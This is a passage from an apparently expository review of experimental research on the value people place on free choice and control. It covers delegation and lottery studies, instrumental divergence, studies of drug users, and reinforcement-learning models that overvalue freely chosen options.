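That is a large premium, half of what the guess was worth. Overconfidence may explain more of it than the correction accounts for. Participants estimated their accuracy only once, at the end, but they saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate. Someone who expects to be right 57% of the time overall may feel sure about some pairs and clueless about others, and will decide for themselves when they have a hunch, whereas the correction treats all the pairs alike. Participants may also have doubted the advisors' advertised success rates, especially if they had begun to suspect that the winning shapes were random.

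Refusing help also cost participants little real money. At the end, the experimenters drew ten of the 120 delegation trials and paid the average result. Participants' decisions earned them about 70p less per trial than the best possible decisions would have, and because the payment was an average, they also lost about 70p in total. Giving up £3 on a single trial reduced a participant's expected payment by less than 3p.

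Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also argue that participants knew they were paying for control, because their estimates of how often they had delegated correctly were close to the truth on average. But a participant can know that about a quarter of these decisions were wrong without knowing that nearly all the errors were refusals to delegate. The accuracy of the estimates therefore doesn't show that people made these errors on purpose.

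An earlier experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe, gives a smaller figure. People could bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Given what they believed about their chances, they should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. This lost them between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings. This result also depends on measuring beliefs accurately, since a small error in measuring people's confidence would look the same as a preference for control.

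### Making the options equal for each person

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, avoid much of this problem by finding two equally liked options for each participant. The participant then can't pick well or badly, so it makes no difference how skilled they are or what anyone else would pick.

Each participant made ten decisions between two lotteries. Lottery A paid 1,600 points with a 75% chance and 600 points otherwise. Lottery B paid either 600 points or a larger prize, with equal chances, and the larger prize varied between 1,890 and 2,840 points. The two lotteries pay the same on average when the larger prize is 2,100 points, but B is riskier, so a cautious person wants a bigger prize before switching to it. For each decision, an algorithm set the prize that would reveal most about where the person switched from A to B. The algorithm also included checks on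 whether the person answered consistently.

In the second step, participants faced lottery A and their own matched version of B. They could pick one themselves or let another participant pick for them. That other person got a fixed payment and so had nothing to gain from either lottery. The price of picking for oneself varied over ten decisions and was sometimes negative, meaning participants were paid to choose.

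Suppose each lottery is worth U to a participant, making the choice adds d, and the price of choosing is p. Then choosing is worth U + d − p and delegating is worth U. The two are equal when p = d, so the most a person will pay to choose is d. If d is zero, the person should refuse to pay even one point and should accept any bonus.

The 1,422 participants, recruited online, would pay an average of 67 points to choose, or 5% of lottery A's average payout. About 54% would pay something to choose, 19% would pay nothing either way, and 27% would pay to have someone else choose. Those who liked choosing would pay an average of 14% of the lottery's value to do so, and those who disliked it would pay 9% to avoid it. The median was 12 points, less than 1% of the lottery's value, so the typical participant had almost no preference, and a minority with strong preferences accounted for most of the average.

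The method works only if the matched lotteries were equally attractive. For the roughly half of participants who gave highly consistent answers, the plausible switching points lay on average 13 points from the prize the algorithm settled on. Since B pays the larger prize half the time, an error of 13 points makes one lottery about 6.5 points better than the other. A person who picks the better lottery, instead of leaving the choice to someone who picks each half the time, gains about 3 points. The consistent participants would pay 76 points on average, far more than this gain.

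Freundt and colleagues also recorded which option people picked after keeping the choice. Of 743 participants, 49.3% picked A and 50.7% picked B. Indifference would produce an even split, but so would two equal groups with strong and opposite tastes. Stronger evidence for indifference is that people whose version of B had a bigger prize were no more likely to pick it. If the matching had failed and the prizes were too generous for some people, those people should have picked B.

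Freundt and colleagues excluded 370 of their 1,792 participants because those participants' answers gave no usable switching point. These people may have had extreme attitudes to risk or clicked the same button without reading. The results therefore describe only people whose lottery preferences the researchers could measure.

The sums were again small. Ten points were worth less than a penny, and the average participant paid under 7p to choose. Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with students and higher stakes. The average fell to 43 points and the median to zero, and 46% of the students would pay to choose. The difference from the online results could be due to chance. Either way, the preference persisted at higher stakes, which the experiments with euro signs could not test.

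### Who chooses instead

People may pay to choose because they like choosing or because they dislike what happens otherwise. Freundt and colleagues partly separated these motives by replacing the other person with a coin toss. Among the 195 participants in this version, the average price for choosing fell by half, to 33 points. About 47% would still pay to choose, and 31% would pay to let the coin decide.

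So a good part of what looks like a taste for choosing may be a reluctance to let another person decide. The coin version is also the fairer comparison with the animal experiments, which involve no rival chooser. Among its 97 most consistent participants, the average was just 15 points, which chance alone could explain. But individual values varied so widely that the true average for such people could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 50 points. The coin version was also run with new participants more than a year after the main experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

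Some people like or dislike randomness itself, which complicates the results when the alternative to choosing is a coin flip. Someone who dislikes it will pay to choose even without caring about autonomy, while someone who enjoys it will pay for the coin. Freundt and colleagues can't distinguish these motives from a preference for choosing, although randomness alone doesn't explain why people paid twice as much to avoid a human delegate.

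Another lottery experiment had no delegate. Participants chose between one preselected lottery and a pair of lotteries from which they would then have to pick one. They tended to prefer the preselected lottery, and on average they placed a negative value on the extra choice, though about 41% placed a positive value on it. This fits the coin result. When nobody else will make the decision, people on average seem to care much less about making it themselves, and some would rather avoid it.

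Freundt and colleagues gave 791 of their participants standard scales for how much control people feel they have and how much they want. None of these scales was related to the price people would pay. Trust in others wasn't related to it either, which is some evidence that people were not simply afraid the delegate would pick badly. On average, men paid more than women, and people who described themselves as willing to take risks also paid more.

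### Larger populations

Most of these participants were volunteers in Europe, many of them students or regular users of survey sites. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz, 2025) measured the preference in large samples of the general population in nine countries, when choosing had no instrumental value. The preference was widespread, but there were stark differences between countries. Within a country, people who valued self-reliance and personal identity more had a stronger preference.

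It is much better established that countries differ in this preference than why they do. Freundt and Herz find suggestive evidence that the differences correlate with power distance, a measure of how far people in a country accept hierarchy, but not with measures of individualism. They also report that the preference predicts how much companies in a country leave decisions to their managers. With only nine countries, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and a single unusual country can create or remove one.

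The variation between countries suggests that the preference isn't a fixed drive that every human has to the same degree. It could still be a universal drive whose strength depends partly on upbringing.

*Freedom counts* (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options as outside observers, in a setting related to public policy. The great majority judged in a way that gave freedom a value of its own, and most of them ranked the sets by some rule based on size. However, an observer gives up nothing and may be expressing a principle about how governments should treat people. Someone can hold that principle and still be glad when another person makes a choice for them.

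Feldhaus and colleagues estimated the monetary value of having a free rather than constrained choice in an online experiment with real incentives. They treated the value of choosing as a separate part of utility from the value of what a person ends up with, and estimated it at 8.9% of the money participants had been given. This is close to the 5% from the lotteries, but that figure is a share of what a lottery pays on average, not of participants' starting money. It is safer to conclude only that both experiments found a modest positive average.

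All of these prices are well below the £2.50 that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured for a guess worth £5. The designs differ in many ways, but the gap is in the direction we would expect if hunches and distrust of the advisors inflated the larger figure. The lottery method leaves the fewest other reasons to pay for a choice, and its estimates are among the smallest.

### When people would rather not choose

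A preference this small is easy to overturn, and a bad option in the set can do it. Rost, Hemmes and Alvero (2014) found that people's preference for free choice weakened when the free side included poor alternatives. This seems to conflict with the first experiment by Munuera and colleagues, in which the average barely changed when one free image became worthless.

The average combined two opposite trends. Sixteen of the 58 volunteers chose as if the value of the free square depended on its worst image as well as its best. Most of them preferred the free square when all the images were rewarded equally, but they picked it less as the gap between the images' rewards widened. The most extreme of them avoided it even though they rarely or never pressed the bad image. The remaining volunteers picked the free square more often as the gap widened. These trends are partly a product of the analysis,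 because Munuera and colleagues sorted people by which learning model fitted their choices and then compared the groups on the same choices. Still, some volunteers clearly avoided the free square when it risked missing a guaranteed reward.

Those volunteers resemble the pigeons that avoided a link with a tiny immediate meal. Both groups seldom made mistakes, but a mistake would have lost them a lot. A person who worries about pressing the wrong key may prefer only one working key, even if that mistake is unlikely.

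Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found no sign that losses also make people delegate more, as they might if a bad outcome feels worse when one has only oneself to blame. Participants delegated on 28.6% of gain trials and 29.3% of loss trials, and the evidence favoured no difference by more than five to one. Every participant was happier in the gain trials, so they clearly noticed the losses.

But that experiment gave participants very little opportunity to feel regret. During the delegation trials, they never saw whether a guess was right. They got a single total at the end, based on ten trials they could not identify. To regret a decision, people need some idea of what would have happened otherwise, and these participants could not tell which decisions had lost them money. The result shows that people will keep control over possible losses when they won't find out which ones they caused,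 though medical patients and investors usually do find out.

In another experiment, participants preferred to choose between gains themselves, but most gave up the choice for better pay when choosing could lead to losses or was expensive. Choosing made people more satisfied with their gains but didn't change how they felt about their losses. These findings on losses conflict with the London results, so the effect of losses remains unsettled. It probably depends on how much money is at stake and whether people see the results of their decisions.

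Some people may avoid choosing because they find the decision hard. Freundt and colleagues found that 34% of their moderately consistent participants would pay to delegate, compared with 22% of the most consistent ones. A person who wavers between two lotteries has more reason to delegate than one who knows which they prefer. But since some of the most consistent participants would also pay, confused answers don't fully explain the aversion to choosing.

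Too many options can also put people off, a problem known as choice overload. In the best-known demonstration, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a grocery shop with either 24 jams or six. The larger display drew more shoppers, but only 3% of those who stopped bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one. Later experiments often failed to find such an effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between experiments. In another meta-analysis, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) explained some of these differences by showing that overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare, the decision was difficult or people didn't know what they wanted. These experiments compare large sets with small ones, so they provide little evidence on whether people prefer two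 options to one.

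## Control over outcomes versus having several options

A vending machine with two buttons that both dispense cola gives the customer a free choice of button but no control over the drink. If one button dispenses water instead, the customer controls which drink comes out, even if they like both equally. A preference for free choice could therefore be a preference for selecting, for controlling outcomes, or for both.

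Many subjects in the experiments so far could choose but couldn't control the reward. Catania's pigeons got the same food from either key, and when every image gave a reward half the time, the volunteers tested by Munuera and colleagues couldn't change their chances of getting one. Both groups preferred free choice anyway, so the preference doesn't require control over the reward. Control might make the preference stronger, but testing that requires a way to measure control.

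### Measuring control

Instrumental divergence measures how far the available actions differ in the outcomes they are likely to produce. Each action has a probability distribution, a list of the chances of every possible outcome. The usual way to compare two such lists is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For actions with distributions P₁ and P₂, it is

D = ½ Σ P₁(o) log₂[P₁(o) / M(o)] + ½ Σ P₂(o) log₂[P₂(o) / M(o)],

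where the sums run over all outcomes o, and M(o) is the average of P₁(o) and P₂(o).

In *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, Mistry and Liljeholm (2016) applied this measure to imaginary slot machines that paid out tokens in three colours. One kind of machine produced the colours with probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0), and the other kind with probabilities (0, 0.3, 0.7). The average of the two is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35). For the first machine, the first colour contributes 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.35) = 0.7, the second contributes 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) = 0, and the third contributes nothing because this machine never produces it. The second machine's total is also 0.7, so the divergence is ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.7 bits. If both machines had the same distribution, every ratio would be 1 and every logarithm 0, so the divergence would be 0.

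A bit is the amount of information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose someone sees a token and has to say which of the two machines it came from. The first and third colours identify the machine, but the second gives no information about it. A token therefore identifies its machine 70% of the time, so the divergence is 0.7 bits. Two actions with no outcomes in common have a divergence of 1 bit, the maximum for two actions.

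The calculation uses the tokens' colours but not their values. Two machines can therefore have a high divergence even when they pay equally well. A high divergence gives a player control only if the player can choose between the machines. If a computer picks the machine, a player who knows which one it picked can predict the colour better but can't influence it.

### Choosing a room

In the first experiment, 24 students played the part of gamblers in a casino with two machines of each kind. Before each block of six plays, a student picked one of two rooms, each with two machines, and had to stay there. A mixed room had one machine of each kind, with a divergence of 0.7 bits, and a uniform room had two of the same kind, with a divergence of 0. The students had already practised on each machine until their estimates of its probabilities were close to the true values.

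In 12 of the 36 blocks, players chose between a mixed room and a uniform room with the same expected value. Each machine's more common colour was worth $2, and the colour they shared was worth $1, so every machine paid an average of 0.7 × $2 + 0.3 × $1 = $1.70 per play. The rooms also had the same outcome entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the token is once the player has picked a machine.

The students preferred the mixed room. Their average preference was about one standard deviation above an even split (d = 1.02). If preferences follow a bell curve, about 85% of such students would pick the mixed room more than half the time. They earned about the same in both rooms, $10.84 per block in mixed rooms and $10.72 in uniform ones. However, they knew the money was imaginary.

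Mistry and Liljeholm also argue that the students gave up money for control. In eight blocks, the uniform room was worth $2.30 per play and the mixed room $1.95, and the students showed no reliable preference. In another eight, the uniform room was worth only $1.60, and they strongly preferred the mixed room. The rooms differed by 35 cents in both cases, so the uneven response suggests that control made up for some of the lost money.

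But $1.95 is the average of the two machines in the mixed room, which are worth $2.30 and $1.60 per play. A student who played only the better machine would earn $2.30 per play, the same as in the good uniform room and 70 cents more than in the bad one. Someone who cared only about money would therefore have no preference between the mixed room and the good uniform room, but would strongly prefer the mixed room to the bad one. The students' choices fit that pattern, so these blocks are evidence of option value and not of a willingness to pay for control.

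### When a computer plays instead

The mixed room also offered more variety, because its machines could produce all three colours and a uniform room's only two. People sometimes accept worse odds to get more varied bets. In their second experiment, Mistry and Liljeholm therefore had another 24 students choose between playing in one room themselves and having a computer play in the other. The computer alternated between its two machines, so it got the full variety of tokens without giving the student any control.

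The students picked the mixed room more often when they would be playing in it themselves than when the computer would. Their preference for playing over letting the computer play was also stronger when both rooms were mixed than when both were uniform. Both differences were moderate, about half a standard deviation, and would arise by chance about 3% or 4% of the time. Choosing between two identical machines was less attractive than choosing between two different ones, but the comparison doesn't show that it had no attraction.

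When the computer would play in the mixed room and the student in the uniform one, the students were evenly split between the two rooms. Mistry and Liljeholm suggest that variety loses its appeal without control. But the computer's room offered more variety and the student's offered a choice, so we'd also expect an even split if the students liked variety and choosing about equally. Having the students choose between two computer-played rooms would have distinguished these explanations.

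*Flexible control as surrogate reward or dynamic reward maximization* (Liljeholm, 2022) included that comparison in an experiment with 120 people recruited online. Participants picked the room with the higher divergence 54% of the time when the computer would play in both rooms, and 58% of the time when they would play themselves. The four-point difference is the part of the preference that depends on control, and it was barely statistically significant. The divergences were at most 0.29 bits, much smaller than in the casino experiment with students, which may be why the effect was small.

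### Control in current and recovering drug users

In *Substance use and the value of control*, Giovanni and Liljeholm (2026) used a similar task to test whether drug use changes the preference. They suspected it might, because many drugs affect dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to send signals. The 133 participants reported current or past use of stimulants, opioids, sedatives or alcohol, and most had used more than one. Current users of a substance had taken it within the last month, and recovering users had gone without it for at least three months.

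Each participant made 48 choices between rooms, with four plays after each choice. Pie charts showed the probability of each colour, and labels showed who would pick the machines. Giovanni and Liljeholm described the value of a room as

V = E$ + γ × F × D,

where E$ is the money the participant has learned to expect from the room, F is 1 for free choice and 0 for forced choice, D is the divergence between the two machines, and γ is the weight the participant gives to control. Because the model multiplies F by D, control adds nothing if the computer picks the machines or if both machines are the same. A second model dropped D, so that free choice had the same value in every room, and a third used only the money.

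Recovering users preferred rooms with control, as healthy volunteers had in earlier experiments, but current users did not, whichever substance they used. The difference was clearest for stimulants such as cocaine and amphetamine. These were also the only substances for which recent use reliably changed the effect of having free choice and divergence together.

The models give weaker support than the average choices do. Giovanni and Liljeholm scored each model on how well it fit the choices, with a penalty for extra parameters, so a lower score is better. For recovering stimulant users, the control model scored 63.8, the free-choice model 66.8 and the money model 67.8. For current users, all three scored about 68. A model that treats 48 choices as coin flips would score about 66.5, so none of the models predicted current users' choices better than chance. The estimated weight on control was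 0.35 for recovering users and 0.19 for current users, but this difference wasn't statistically reliable.

The comparison also can't show that drugs cause the loss of preference. Giovanni and Liljeholm point out that people who value control more may be better at giving up drugs. They tested each person only once, relied on self-reported drug use, and did not include a group who had never used these substances.

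### A practical reason to want control

All three studies gave participants a practical reason to prefer control, because the values of the colours could change after they had committed to a room. In the experiments with students, the values changed about every fourth block, and the experimenters announced each change. After a change, a uniform room could pay $2.30 or $1.60 per play, depending on its type of machine, while a mixed room always contained a machine that paid $2.30. A student who expected another change could therefore prefer the mixed room as insurance.

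In the later experiments, participants knew from the start that the values would change every round and that they would see the new ones only after picking a room. Some colours could also lose them money. For example, two machines might have the distributions (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0.7), with the first and third colours each equally likely to win or lose a dollar. The shared colour affects both machines equally, so this calculation omits it. With both kinds of machine available, the player can expect to win 70 cents per play unless both the first and third colours lose money, which happens a quarter of the time. The average is ¾ × 70 − ¼ × 70 = 35 cents. With two machines of the same kind, the player is equally likely to win or lose 70 cents, for an average of 0. Given what participants knew, control is worth 35 cents per play, and a participant who wants money should prefer it.

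The experimenters tried to exclude this explanation by matching the payoffs. Liljeholm set the colour values so that participants who played well could expect about 39 cents per play in a room with no divergence and 38 cents in the room with the most divergence. Giovanni and Liljeholm made sure rooms with low divergence paid at least as much as rooms with high divergence, and forced-choice rooms at least as much as free-choice ones. A participant who learned only from past payoffs would have had no reason to prefer control.

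Even with matched payoffs, the preference for control could still be instrumental, based on planning for higher rewards. Participants chose before they knew the colour values, and their instructions implied that these values were unpredictable. They had no indication that the experimenters had removed the usual advantage of control. They could discover this only by comparing average payoffs across many rounds, and each round had just four plays with a new set of values.

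Liljeholm tested this explanation by comparing two models of the participants' choices. One treated divergence as a reward in itself, with an adjustable weight. The other, a planning model, went through the possible values of each colour, from a loss of $3 to a gain of $3, found the better machine in each case, and averaged the results. If the computer was playing, the planning model averaged the two machines instead. In simulations, the planning model earned more money than the model that rewarded divergence.

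The planning model fitted participants' choices better than the model that treated divergence as rewarding, and Liljeholm concludes that people use divergence for planning and don't find it rewarding in itself. Part of the advantage could come from the scoring, which penalizes the second model's one extra adjustable parameter by a little over two points for each participant with 48 choices. The planning model also fitted better than a model that ignored divergence and had the same number of adjustable parameters.

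Neither model explains all of the behaviour. Participants avoided rooms with two identical machines even when the computer was going to play and they had no control in any room. They may have found identical machines dull or suspicious. The planning model also included a separate bonus for free choice, so its success shows only that the additional value of having different machines could come from planning. Free choice may still have had value of its own.

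The same problem affects the results with drug users. Giovanni and Liljeholm describe their control term as intrinsic motivation, but they didn't compare it with the planning model. Current users may value control less, or they may be less inclined to plan for colour values they haven't seen. In rooms with control, current users earned as much of the available money as recovering users did, but this doesn't rule out a difference in planning. Participants could see the colour values when they picked a machine, so picking one well required less foresight than picking a room.

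Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might shrink or disappear if the token values stayed fixed. They also suggest that it could persist, because people may have come to prefer control in general as a result of their constantly changing needs in ordinary life. If so, the preference would be present even where it serves no purpose, as the free-choice preference seems to be.

### Weakening the link between choices and outcomes

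Another way to test the value of control is to let people choose but reduce how much their choices affect the outcome. In *Distinguishing between intrinsic and instrumental sources of the value of choice*, Devine and colleagues (2024) varied the mutual information between choices and outcomes in two experiments with 100 participants each. Participants first decided whether to make a choice at all.

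Mutual information measures how much knowing a person's choice reduces uncertainty about the outcome. If a gambler uses the two kinds of slot machine equally often, the uncertainty about the next colour is 1.58 bits for someone who doesn't know which machine the gambler is using and 0.88 bits for someone who does. The mutual information is the difference, 0.7 bits, which is the same as the instrumental divergence. The two measures are always equal when a person uses two actions equally often.

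Participants clearly preferred having a choice, but the preference weakened when their choices had less influence on the outcomes. Devine and colleagues conclude that people prefer choice partly because they assume it will help them get what they want, and that the preference isn't purely intrinsic. The result counts against the idea that people value only the act of selecting, since that act stayed the same when its influence fell. But someone who valued control for its own sake would also lose interest in choosing as control decreased, so the result doesn't show why control matters to people.

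Munuera and colleagues found a much weaker effect in their third experiment, which tested 36 adults. This was the version where the computer chose at random between two images after a forced pick. On some trials, the computer swapped the image the participant had selected for the other one, and a red marker jumped across the screen. Swaps occurred on 0%, 15% or 30% of trials, depending on the block, and were equally likely after free and forced picks. Every image gave a reward 75% of the time.

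Participants kept most of their preference for choosing even when image swaps removed nearly nine tenths of their control over which image they ended up with. Without swaps, they picked the free square 69% of the time. This fell by 2.4 percentage points when the computer swapped 15% of the images and by 5.4 points when it swapped 30%. Neither the first drop nor the overall trend can be told apart from chance. Participants' control, measured by instrumental divergence, fell from 1 bit without swaps to 0.39 bits at 15% and 0.12 bits at 30%.

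People may have felt they lost less control than divergence indicates, because they still got the image they selected in at least 70% of trials. The experiment was also too small to rule out a larger effect. The confidence interval for the trend runs from a small rise to a drop of about 15 points in the block with the most swaps, nearly three times the drop observed. Every participant began with the block without swaps, so some may have carried a habit of picking the free square into later blocks.

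The swaps had a clearer effect on participants who had just picked the forced square. As swaps became more common, these participants were less likely to return to the free square. Those who had just picked the free square were as likely as before to pick it again. Munuera and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reduced control makes free choice less attractive. The result fits that interpretation, but the effect appeared in only one of the two kinds of trial, and the overall preference for the free square hardly changed.

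The two sets of results may differ because Devine and colleagues weakened the link between choices and eventual outcomes, while the swaps affected only which image appeared. Every image had the same chance of producing a reward, so the participants who experienced swaps had no control over their rewards to begin with, and losing control over the images did not make rewards less likely. A person who wants control because it is useful would care about losing control over outcomes but might ignore losing control over the images.

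### Selecting and controlling

The evidence suggests that people like to choose even when they have no real control over the reward. *Choosing to choose or not* (Shoval, Karsh and Eitam, 2022) reports six experiments in which participants tried both choosing for themselves and having a computer choose, with identical outcomes. When they then decided which version to repeat, about 83% preferred to choose for themselves. Similarly, people preferred free choice among images that all paid equally often, even when the computer swapped nearly a third of them.

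However, some of these people may have believed that they had control. In the experiment with swaps, participants behaved as if some images were better than others. When they picked freely and no swap followed, their odds of picking the same image again were about three times as high after a reward as after no reward. After a swap, they tended to repeat their original choice whether or not they had been rewarded. Munuera and colleagues suggest that they were trying to keep a sense of control. More simply, they may have ignored rewards from images they hadn't chosen. Either way, their apparent preference for choosing could partly be a preference for control that they mistakenly thought they had.

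Actual control seems to strengthen the preference mainly when it could be useful. The effect is clearest in tasks where the values of the outcomes might change or where choices affected the outcome. When rewards stayed fixed in the first experiment by Munuera and colleagues, more control made little difference to how often volunteers picked the free square. Control was measured as the divergence between the two free images in how often each gave a reward. It was 0 bits when both gave a reward half the time, 0.19 bits when they did so 75% and 25% of the time, and 1 bit when one always did and the other never did. But the blocks with more control also had a worse second image, so a liking for control and a dislike of bad options could have cancelled each other out.

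People therefore seem to prefer both selecting and controlling, but the evidence for an intrinsic preference is stronger for selecting. People may find control more attractive only because they are planning for changes in what outcomes are worth. An experiment could test this by repeating the choice between mixed and uniform rooms with participants who know that every machine is worth the same and that token values will never change. If they still preferred the mixed room when they played themselves, but not when a computer played, planning for changing values could not explain the preference.

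## Learning rules that overvalue free choice

People who prefer to choose between equally good images may be overestimating the rewards from their own choices. If they learn more from rewards that follow their own choices, they will overvalue both the chosen image and the square that offered the choice. They would then prefer that square even if they placed no value on choosing itself. Other biases in learning could have a similar effect, but each would produce a different pattern of preference as the chance of reward changes.

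### Faster learning from gains

In *A reinforcement learning mechanism responsible for the valuation of free choice*, Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014) argue that people learn more from an unexpected reward when it follows a free choice. Participants in their experiment preferred winning pictures they had chosen to equally successful ones they had been required to take. The experiment took place at Brown University and had 80 participants (Brown University, 2014). The pictures were Japanese characters whose chances of winning a point, rather than losing one, ranged from 20% to 80%. After the learning phase, participants saw the characters in pairs and picked the one they thought more likely to win.

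Earlier demonstrations of this kind were easier to explain in other ways. Suppose someone rates two holidays equally, picks one, and afterwards rates it higher. Niv and colleagues point out that having to decide may have made the person work out which one they already preferred. Cockburn and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each freely chosen character with a different character that had the same record of wins and losses.

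In the simplest learning models, an estimate moves by the same fraction of the prediction error whether the news is good or bad. Cockburn and colleagues changed this by enlarging the update whenever a free choice turned out better than expected. In a simplified version of their rule, the value V of an image changes as follows after a reward r:

V ← V + a × (r − V) if r is higher than V,

V ← V + b × (r − V) if r is lower than V.

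After a forced choice, the two learning rates a and b are equal. After a free choice, a is larger.

Suppose the image gives a reward of 1 with probability p and otherwise gives 0. A reward raises V by a(1 − V), and a miss lowers it by bV. The average change per trial is

p·a·(1 − V) − (1 − p)·b·V.

V stops drifting when this equals zero, which happens at

V = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

If a and b are equal, V settles around p, the correct value. With p = 0.5, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, it settles around 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75. The learner values an image that is rewarded half the time as if it were rewarded three quarters of the time, and the same error carries over to the free square. If the reward is certain, p = 1 and V settles at 1 whatever the learning rates are, because there are no misses to underweight.

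This formula is too simple to explain the experiment. With the same learning rates, the learned value of a character that wins 20% of the time would settle at 0.43, which is 0.23 too high, while the value of one that wins 80% of the time would settle at 0.92, which is 0.12 too high. The bias should therefore have been larger for the 20% character, but participants showed no bias among characters that lost more often than they won. Short training could explain some of this, because after a single trial the average excess is proportional to p, which makes it four times as large for the 80% character as for the 20% one.

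### Two pathways and a gene

The full model divides learning between two pathways in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Each action has a go pathway that promotes it and a no-go pathway that holds it back. Dopamine carries the prediction error, so an unexpected reward strengthens the go connections and weakens the no-go ones. According to Brown University, one of the model's main predictions was that the bias would appear only for rewarding items.

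Cockburn and colleagues developed the model to study credit assignment, the problem of strengthening only the connections that led to a reward. When the go signals for one action become strong enough, a region called the substantia nigra pars reticulata stops blocking that action. In the model, it also stops restraining nearby dopamine cells, so an unexpected reward that follows has a larger effect. On a forced trial, the instruction determines the action, and the reward does not have this larger effect. Cockburn and colleagues therefore describe the preference as a by-product of a mechanism that makes learning signals more accurate. Cockburn told the university that the group expected the preference to emerge from the model, although they had not set out to explain it.

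The researchers also tested participants for variants of three genes related to dopamine. One, DARPP-32, affects how strongly dopamine changes connections in the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that contains the two pathways. In people with one variant of this gene, the preference for freely chosen characters was strongest when the characters won 80% of the time, and it weakened as the chance of winning fell. In the other participants, it was strongest at 60% and weakened as the chance of winning rose. The model reproduced both patterns when the researchers changed the balance between go and no-go learning.

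This result ties the preference to learning in the basal ganglia, but it doesn't show how free choice amplifies that learning. Niv and colleagues note that the two genetic groups probably didn't differ in this amplification. The sample is also small for a genetic comparison, and links between single genes and behaviour found in samples this size often fail to replicate.

Free choice might instead work through attention. Niv and colleagues suggest that people may attend more closely when they have to earn rewards by choosing well than when they follow instructions. But extra attention to every outcome would raise both a and b, and if the two rates stay equal, V still settles around p. The bias would arise only if people attended more to gains in particular. *My choice, my actions* (2024), an EEG study of outcome monitoring, builds on earlier findings that freedom to choose increases the brain's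 processing of both positive and negative feedback.

Another possible explanation is that an item's perceived value fluctuates from moment to moment. People tend to choose an item when its value is temporarily high, whereas on matched forced trials the fluctuations average out to zero. Niv and colleagues reject this explanation because it predicts a stronger bias among low-value items, but in the experiment the bias appeared only among high-value items.

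### Good news about one's own choices

Chambon and colleagues (2020) found a similar asymmetry in the four experiments in *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*. They varied whether participants chose freely, how often the options paid, and whether a choice required pressing a key or not pressing it. Participants learned more from good news than from bad news, but only about their free choices. The bias was the same for high and low rewards, and for pressing and not pressing, so it seems to depend on the decision rather than the movement. *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices*, a summary from the École normale supérieure in Paris, suggests that people interpret events differently depending on how much control they think they have.

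The bias seems to favour news that confirms a choice, rather than good news in general. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* reports that people learned more from good news about the option they had chosen, but more from bad news about the option they had rejected. Both errors make the choice look better than it was. Participants with a stronger bias did worse when the better and worse options swapped places.

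However, a habit of repeating choices can look like biased learning. Someone who picks the same image again after it went unrewarded may have given that outcome too little weight, or may just tend to repeat choices. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, show that the usual statistical remedy, a model that includes both tendencies, doesn't fully separate them. They simulated learners that repeated their choices but learned equally from good and bad outcomes, and fitting the model still produced a learning bias in nearly all of the simulated experiments. In one task, this false bias persisted until the simulated learner had completed about 7,000 trials, while participants in such experiments usually complete 200 to 400.

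Vidal-Perez and colleagues then checked whether the bias in real data was larger than habit alone would produce. Of ten published experiments, five passed this test when the researchers measured the bias as the difference between the two learning rates, and four passed when they divided that difference by the sum of the rates. Two of the four experiments by Chambon and colleagues passed with each measure, but only one passed with both. With all ten experiments combined, the evidence for biased learning was still strong. This supports a general tendency to learn more from confirming outcomes, but it doesn't test whether free choice causes that tendency.

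A newer experiment looked for the effect without estimating learning rates. Mittelstädt, Mackenzie and Leuthold (2024), in *The influence of reward and loss outcomes*, had 43 people classify either a letter or a patch of coloured dots. Participants could choose the task on half the trials, and only one task was available on the rest. A correct answer earned ten points half the time, at random. After a freely chosen task, participants switched to the other task on 16.4% of trials if they had just earned points and 23.7% if they hadn't. After a forced task, the figures were 29.0% and 29.8%, so the reward made almost no difference.

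That is what amplified learning predicts, and a further experiment with rewards found the same pattern. But the pattern didn't appear when participants could lose points. Avoiding a loss is also better than expected, so a rule that amplifies every positive prediction error should have produced the pattern there too. Nor did the pattern appear when Mittelstädt and colleagues separated choosing a task from performing it. In the first two experiments, participants were also more likely overall to repeat a freely chosen task than a forced one, the kind of habit that can be mistaken for biased learning.

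### A bonus for choosing

The free-choice bonus changes the reward instead of the learning rate. Munuera and colleagues add a fixed amount, ρ, to whatever a volunteer receives after picking the free square:

reward used for learning = actual reward + ρ.

The learner then applies the ordinary rule with a single learning rate for gains and losses. The learned value of an image that gives a reward with probability p settles around p + ρ when the choice is free and around p when it is forced. The bonus ρ can also be negative, for someone who dislikes choosing.

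The experiment that raised the forced image's reward rate gives a rough estimate of this bonus. On average, volunteers were indifferent between a free image rewarded 75% of the time and a forced one rewarded about 88% of the time. If the bonus accounts for the whole difference, it is worth about 0.13 of a reward on every free trial, including trials with no reward.

An even simpler model would leave the values unchanged and make people more likely to pick the free square. Munuera and colleagues found that the bonus fitted the choices better than this constant bias. The bonus affects later value estimates, so it can change the preference as a person learns. The volunteers kept learning during the test, since their odds of repeating a first-stage pick were 1.72 times as high after a reward as after a miss.

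### The higher of two noisy estimates

Maximization bias can produce a preference for free choice without extra rewards or unequal learning rates. It arises in Q-learning, a standard method in which a learner values a situation by the best action available there. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the estimates for the two free images, the value F of the free square changes by

F ← F + α × [max(Q₁, Q₂) − F].

The forced square leads to a single image, so its value follows that image's estimate. If both images behind the free square have the same true value but one has been rewarded more by chance, the free square takes on that image's higher estimate.

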